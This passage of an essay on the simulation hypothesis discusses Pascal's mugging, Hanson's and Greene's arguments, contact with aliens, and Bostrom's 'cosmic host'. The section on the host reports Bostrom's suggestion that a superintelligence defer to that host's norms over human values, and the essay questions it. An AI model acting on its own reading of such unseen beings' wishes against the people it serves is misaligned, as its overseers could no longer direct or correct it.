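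|---|---|---|
| All of our universe in full detail, under our physics | Vazza | Almost certainly impossible |
| The whole Earth, at the resolution of neutrinos, under our physics | Vazza | Very improbable |
| A cubic grid with points more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart | Beane and colleagues | Excluded by the energies of cosmic rays |
| A much finer grid | Beane and colleagues | Cosmic rays can't reveal it |
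| Local quantum Monte Carlo for all matter | Ringel and Kovrizhin | Fails for some states of matter |
| Details that depend on what observers could know | Campbell and colleagues | Proposed experiments could count against it |
| Any simulation that runs on an ordinary computer | Faizal and colleagues | Nothing, if Redden is right |
| Only what people notice, or simulators with different physics | None of these | Still possible |

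If someone is 30% confident that we live in a simulation, and 3 of those 30 percentage points are for the versions that Vazza and Beane and colleagues exclude, then ruling out those versions lowers their confidence only to about 28% (27/97). Bostrom would expect an even smaller drop. He argues that simulators could run a vastly larger number of simplified simulations than complete ones on the same computer, so hardly any of our confidence should have been in complete ones.

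Physics could still make a larger difference by showing how much computation a consistent partial world would require. If simulating convincing surroundings took a billion times as much computation as simulating the brains, Bostrom's planet-sized computer would need about four and a half hours for each history and could still run some two billion histories in a million years. If it took 10³⁰ times as much, a single history would take far longer than the present age of the universe. Neither Bostrom nor Vazza has calculated where between these figures the real amount would fall.

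## How to act towards beings that may not exist

Nobody knows how much computation a convincing simulated world would need, or how often life begins, so whether simulators or other civilisations exist may stay uncertain for a long time. People have to decide how to live in the meantime. Even if they think such beings are unlikely to exist, the right choice also depends on the stakes, which is why most homeowners buy insurance though few expect a fire this year.

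The usual rule is to compare the expected values of the choices. A choice's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a house worth $300,000 counts as a loss of $300. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 2 million chance that Sagan's dragon exists can ignore it if the worst it could do is damage a garage. If it would kill a million people, the expected loss is half a life, and a cheap precaution would be worth taking.

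### Pascal's mugging

The rule becomes hard to accept when the stakes can grow without limit. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal a deal instead. The mugger says he will use magical powers to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶), so the expected gain is 100 happy days, while the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. He can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

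The real Pascal argued that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics often object to the wager's use of infinite values, but every number in Pascal's mugging is finite.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a colossal number of people. The number takes only a few symbols to write in a special notation, but the universe has too few atoms to write it out in full. Preferring simple hypotheses therefore offers little protection, because a threat can become vastly larger while its description hardly gets longer. Yudkowsky worried that an AI system that strictly weighed outcomes by their probability would let such threats outweigh everything on Earth. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour,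 2021), the mugger wants a pint in a pub and, instead of claiming magic powers, appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect the whole future of humanity.

Pascal could answer that a promise becomes less credible as it gets bigger. In Hiller and Hasan's (2023) sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, he lowers the probability as fast as the number of promised days rises, so the offer's expected value never exceeds a millionth of a day. The mugger's boss then says that a huge number of colleagues are silently making the same promise. The number of colleagues rises with the number of days offered, so the expected value again grows without limit. Pascal could make his probabilities fall even faster, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

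He could also stop treating 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000. If there is a limit to how good any outcome can be, a low enough probability of receiving a reward always outweighs its size. The drawback is that, near the limit, saving another billion people would add almost no value.

### Simulators with opposite wishes

Hiller and Hasan prefer a different reply, in which a stranger in the alley points out that some other powerful being might reward Pascal for *keeping* his wallet. That is no less likely than the mugger's story, so the two possibilities cancel out and Pascal can decide on ordinary grounds.

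Suppose someone is wondering whether to paint their front door red. One possible simulator would give a million extra years of happy life to anyone with a red door, and another would give the same to anyone whose door is another colour. If each simulator has a probability of one in a billion, either choice has an expected reward of a thousandth of a year, so the owner should choose the colour they like.

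| Credence in the simulator who likes red | Credence in the one who doesn't | Reward | Expected gain from painting the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 million years | None |
| 1.1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 million years | 53 minutes |
| 1.1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 trillion years | 100 years |

The bottom row illustrates Yudkowsky's objection to this kind of reply. Unless the probabilities match exactly, a tiny difference between them decides the choice once the stakes are large enough. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to think the strange rewards on one side are worth more in total than those on the other. This is convincing for the door, because nothing suggests that simulators like red, and the extra tenth of a billionth is made up. It is less clearly so for the mugger, who has at least told Pascal what he will do. But Hiller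 and Hasan point out that someone with such powers would have little need for a wallet, so asking for it is evidence that he doesn't have them.

Small probabilities of good and harm do not always cancel out. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal avoids frivolous drives because the greenhouse gases from his car are a little more likely to do harm than good. He also steps back from the mugger because standing close makes him more likely to be knocked out. In both cases he has evidence about which way the effect goes.

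### Living for the simulators' benefit

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) argues that we have some evidence about simulators. People today make simulations for research and, more often, for entertainment, and our descendants may do the same. He says we should base decisions on a weighted average over the worlds we might be living in, so even a modest chance of being simulated should slightly change what we do.

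Hanson's main example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, run for one guest from the future. The simulation might last one night and include only the people in the building. If the guest wandered off into the city, the program might erase the partygoers and replace them with people in the street. A partygoer who suspected this would try to keep everyone entertained and indoors, and would not save for retirement. We can't know anything so specific, but Hanson thinks the possible simulations, on average, give us some reason to do the same.

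It is easy to imagine simulators who would push us the other way.

| Hanson's advice | His reason | A simulator it would not suit |
|---|---|---|
| Be dramatic | Simulators will keep people who entertain them | A historian studying ordinary lives |
| Keep famous people happy | A simulator may be playing one of them, and stop when bored | A player who wants a difficult life |
| Take part in pivotal events | Simulators are less likely to drop the people involved | One who ends the simulation when the event is over |
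| Live a praiseworthy life | Simulators may reward and punish | One whose morals are unlike ours |

Hanson's advice to live more for today is harder to offset, because saving is pointless if a simulation stops early, whatever its makers want. But the effect is small. Someone who sees a 10% chance that they are in a simulation, and a 50% chance that it would stop before they retire, has a 5% chance of saving for nothing, which is lower than most people's risk of dying before retirement.

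Bostrom thinks Hanson's points may be sound, but he considers them weak and partly outweighed by other considerations. He advises acting roughly as we would if we were not simulated, which includes brushing our teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals. This seems right as long as our guesses about simulators' tastes are poor, since the benefits of sleep are well established.

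### Experiments that might end the world

Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, worries about tests such as the search for a grid in cosmic rays. He argues that success might be fatal:

1. Researchers would use ancestor simulations to learn how history might have gone differently. To find out what caused the First World War, for example, they would need to run a great many versions of it.
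2. If the people in one version discovered that they were simulated, and this changed how they behaved, their history would no longer resemble the one the researchers were studying.
3. The researchers might then do what programmers usually do when a program goes wrong, and shut it down.

Greene compares such a test to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A click is weak evidence that the gun is empty, and a shot leaves nobody to benefit from the answer. He adds that if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a giant implosion, they would have needed an extreme reward to justify running it.

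Greene denies that this is Pascal's wager in another form, partly because his stakes are finite. That is not enough, since the stakes in Pascal's mugging are finite too. A better defence is that his argument does not need absurdly small probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we are simulated, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a test would reveal it if we are, and a 10% chance that the simulators would then shut us down. The combined probability is 0.001%, his figure for the collider. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80,000 lives.

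The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about how simulators would react. If they suspected that they were simulated themselves, they might want to know what happens to a civilisation that finds out it is simulated. They might even end the simulations in which nobody looks. Greene allows for simulations designed to study the discovery but treats them as an exception. If such simulations were as common as the kind he fears, the two risks would cancel out, as they do for the red door. The discovery also might not change history much, because people would still have to earn a living and deal with droughts and wars.

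*Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a reply to Greene's newspaper version of the argument, raises another problem. Simulators who noticed our discovery at once would have to be watching closely, so they would also have read about the experiment in the *New York Times* and could fake the result. They would probably have run thousands of similar worlds and seen physicists think of the same test before.

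Bostrom shares Greene's view that a decisive test would be unwise, but doubts that anyone could design one that simulators couldn't fake. He compares trying to "hack the simulation" to smashing two rocks together in the hope of a nuclear explosion. He considers this foolish because it can't work, and thinks it would be even more foolish if it could. Neither he nor Greene objects to philosophical arguments about simulations. People in an unsimulated world would make the same arguments, so making them does not cause our history to diverge from theirs.

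Greene sees another danger in creating our own ancestor simulations, because simulators who wanted to save computing power might shut down any world that started making them. *Don't Fear The Simulators* takes this risk more seriously, but leaves it for the superintelligent machines people would have by then to handle.

### The cosmic host

Hanson and Greene ask what simulators might do to us, while Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, asks what we might owe to a much wider class of powerful beings. He also asks what follows for people building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He defines the "cosmic host" as whatever being or group of beings has the dominant preferences at the largest scale of everything that exists. It might consist of civilisations spread over galaxies, simulators, superintelligences or gods.

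Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because it could exist in so many ways. We may be simulated. The universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. There may be other universes, or a god. Humanity might also create a member of the host later.

Most of these beings could never reach us, but Bostrom thinks they might still have norms that apply here. Advanced civilisations might develop similar values, or cooperate by predicting one another's choices without ever making contact. He gives several reasons why we might respect their norms:

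- The host may treat us better or worse depending on what we do.
- A guest has some moral reason to follow the rules of the house, even odd ones, and we may be in a similar position.
- Beings who know far more than we do about everything else may also know more about morality.

A superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what the norms require and at acting on them. Bostrom therefore suggests building it to be a "good cosmic citizen" that is modest and cooperative and does not insist on human values at any cost. He also thinks the host may want us to build it, and may dislike delays that make it likely we never will. A six-month pause by a leading developer to check its safety mechanisms would worry the host less than a six-month worldwide ban, because campaigners might get the ban extended.

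Bostrom's paper is a draft outline, and he says that it does not cover every relevant consideration. Its argument that the host exists is fairly strong, but the host is probable mainly because it is defined so broadly. The more kinds of being the definition covers, the less we can infer about what they want. To act on the host's norms, we need four things to be true, any of which could be false. If we use invented probabilities of 90% for a host existing, 30% for its members sharing norms, 30% for those norms covering how we build AI, and 10% for our being able to work them out, the chance that all four are true is about 0.8%.

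A host might also prefer that we never build superintelligence. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence loyal to the host would shut itself down if it concluded the host wanted that. But this helps only if we can make it loyal to a host we have never met, and nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will be loyal even to the people who build it. Deferring to the host could also harm people and animals on Earth, who certainly exist. Bostrom warns that caring only about them may be selfish. That is fair if the host exists and our choices affect it, but neither has been shown, so for now his argument gives us more reason to avoid arrogance than to accept any particular sacrifice.

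*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes "Simulation Theology", a worldview for AI systems. An AI with this worldview would believe that it is always observed and that its simulated world exists for humanity's sake, so harming people would endanger the AI too. The paper suggests experiments to test whether this belief would make AI systems safer, but reports no results.

### Sending messages to undetected civilisations

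People can put off deciding what they owe to a cosmic host, but some have already tried to contact other civilisations. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo telescope to send a message lasting less than three minutes towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. In 2017 METI International helped send one to Luyten's Star, about 12 light years away, so a reply could arrive in the early 2040s. No binding treaty prevents anyone with a powerful enough transmitter from doing the same.

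Critics of these messages say a few enthusiasts should not take a risk on everyone's behalf. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared a visit from aliens to Columbus's arrival in America, which went badly for Native Americans. In 2015 the writer David Brin, Elon Musk and others signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages.

Supporters such as the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who sent several messages himself, have replied that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will ever hear anything. Douglas Vakoch, the founder of METI International, adds that silence would not protect us, because aliens able to cross interstellar space could already detect us. Our radio leaks are faint, but oxygen has been detectable in the Earth's atmosphere for about two billion years.

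Vakoch's argument seems to weaken the case for sending messages as well as the case against it. If aliens already know about us, a message tells them little, so it hardly raises either the danger or the chance of a useful reply. He can answer that the dangerous civilisations are the ones with the best telescopes, while a message might reach friendlier ones that have only radio receivers. That is plausible, but it assumes that any civilisation able to harm us can also find us without a message. A civilisation might also detect oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere, assume that the planet has only microbes, and take an interest in us when it receives a message.

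The absence of aliens on Earth is somewhat reassuring because it is strong evidence against civilisations that expand. But it does not rule out a civilisation that stays at home until it notices a rival.

The possible outcomes of sending a message do not cancel as they did for the two simulators. A message makes both good and bad contact more likely, and there is no reason to think the benefit would be as large as the harm. If a message had a one in a billion chance of leading to human extinction, the expected loss would be eight lives, but at one in a trillion it would be less than a hundredth of a life. Nobody knows which figure is closer or can put a number on what we might learn from a friendly reply.

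The best argument for waiting is that we can still send a message later, whereas a message can't be taken back once it is sent. We lose little by waiting while searches are improving, since we may learn from them who is out there. But this will seem true every year, so the delay could turn into a permanent ban that nobody chose. People who want a delay should say what they expect to learn from it. Participants in an international discussion could reasonably allow messages to very distant stars before messages to near ones, since the distant ones put almost nothing at stake for anyone alive.

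### Whether a being exists and whether it can feel

So far we have mainly considered what unseen beings might do to us. We may also affect them, and there we are uncertain both whether they exist and, separately, whether they can feel.

| Being | Does it exist? | If so, can it feel? |
|---|---|---|
| An earthworm in the garden | Yes | Disputed |
| A microbe on Mars | Unknown | Almost certainly not |
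| A living civilisation around another star | Unknown | Very probably |
| A person in a simulation that we run | The program does | Disputed |

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that earthworms can feel, and a 10% chance that a particular star has inhabitants, who would certainly be able to feel. The chance that there is somebody to harm is 10% in both cases, but different evidence would change it. A better telescope could settle whether the star has inhabitants, but it wouldn't help us find out whether worms can feel. It also matters whether our actions can affect the being. A gardener can easily hurt a worm, while hardly anything we do affects the inhabitants of another star, unless we send them a message.

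Space agencies already take precautions for living things that may not exist. In 2003 NASA steered its *Galileo* spacecraft into Jupiter so that it could not crash into Europa, a moon with an ocean under its ice, and contaminate it. Any life on Europa may be only microbes, which probably can't suffer, and NASA also wanted to protect future searches for life there. Because the craft was nearly out of fuel, NASA gave up very little by destroying it, so even a low probability of life was enough to justify the precaution.

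The same distinction helps with Hanson's most troubling advice, to care less about other people because some of them may be "fake". He means crowds run by very simple programs, like extras in a film. A stranger in front of us exists in some sense either way, and the doubt is about whether they feel anything. If there is a 10% chance that we are in a simulation, and half the people in it would be unconscious, the chance that a given stranger can feel is still 95%. Bostrom also suggests that simulators might simulate the extras in detail only when they interact with the main characters. The people we deal with directly would then be the most likely to be conscious. Ignoring a conscious person's pain is also a much worse mistake than being kind to someone who feels nothing, so a 5% doubt is a poor reason to treat anyone differently.

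Doubt about whether simulated people are conscious would matter more if we ran the simulations ourselves. If we simulated a billion people and there was a 1% chance that they were conscious, the expected number of conscious people would be 10 million, although the actual number would be either a billion or zero. We would know how many people our program contained, whereas Pascal, in the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, has only the mugger's word for the size of his reward. We could also choose not to run the program.
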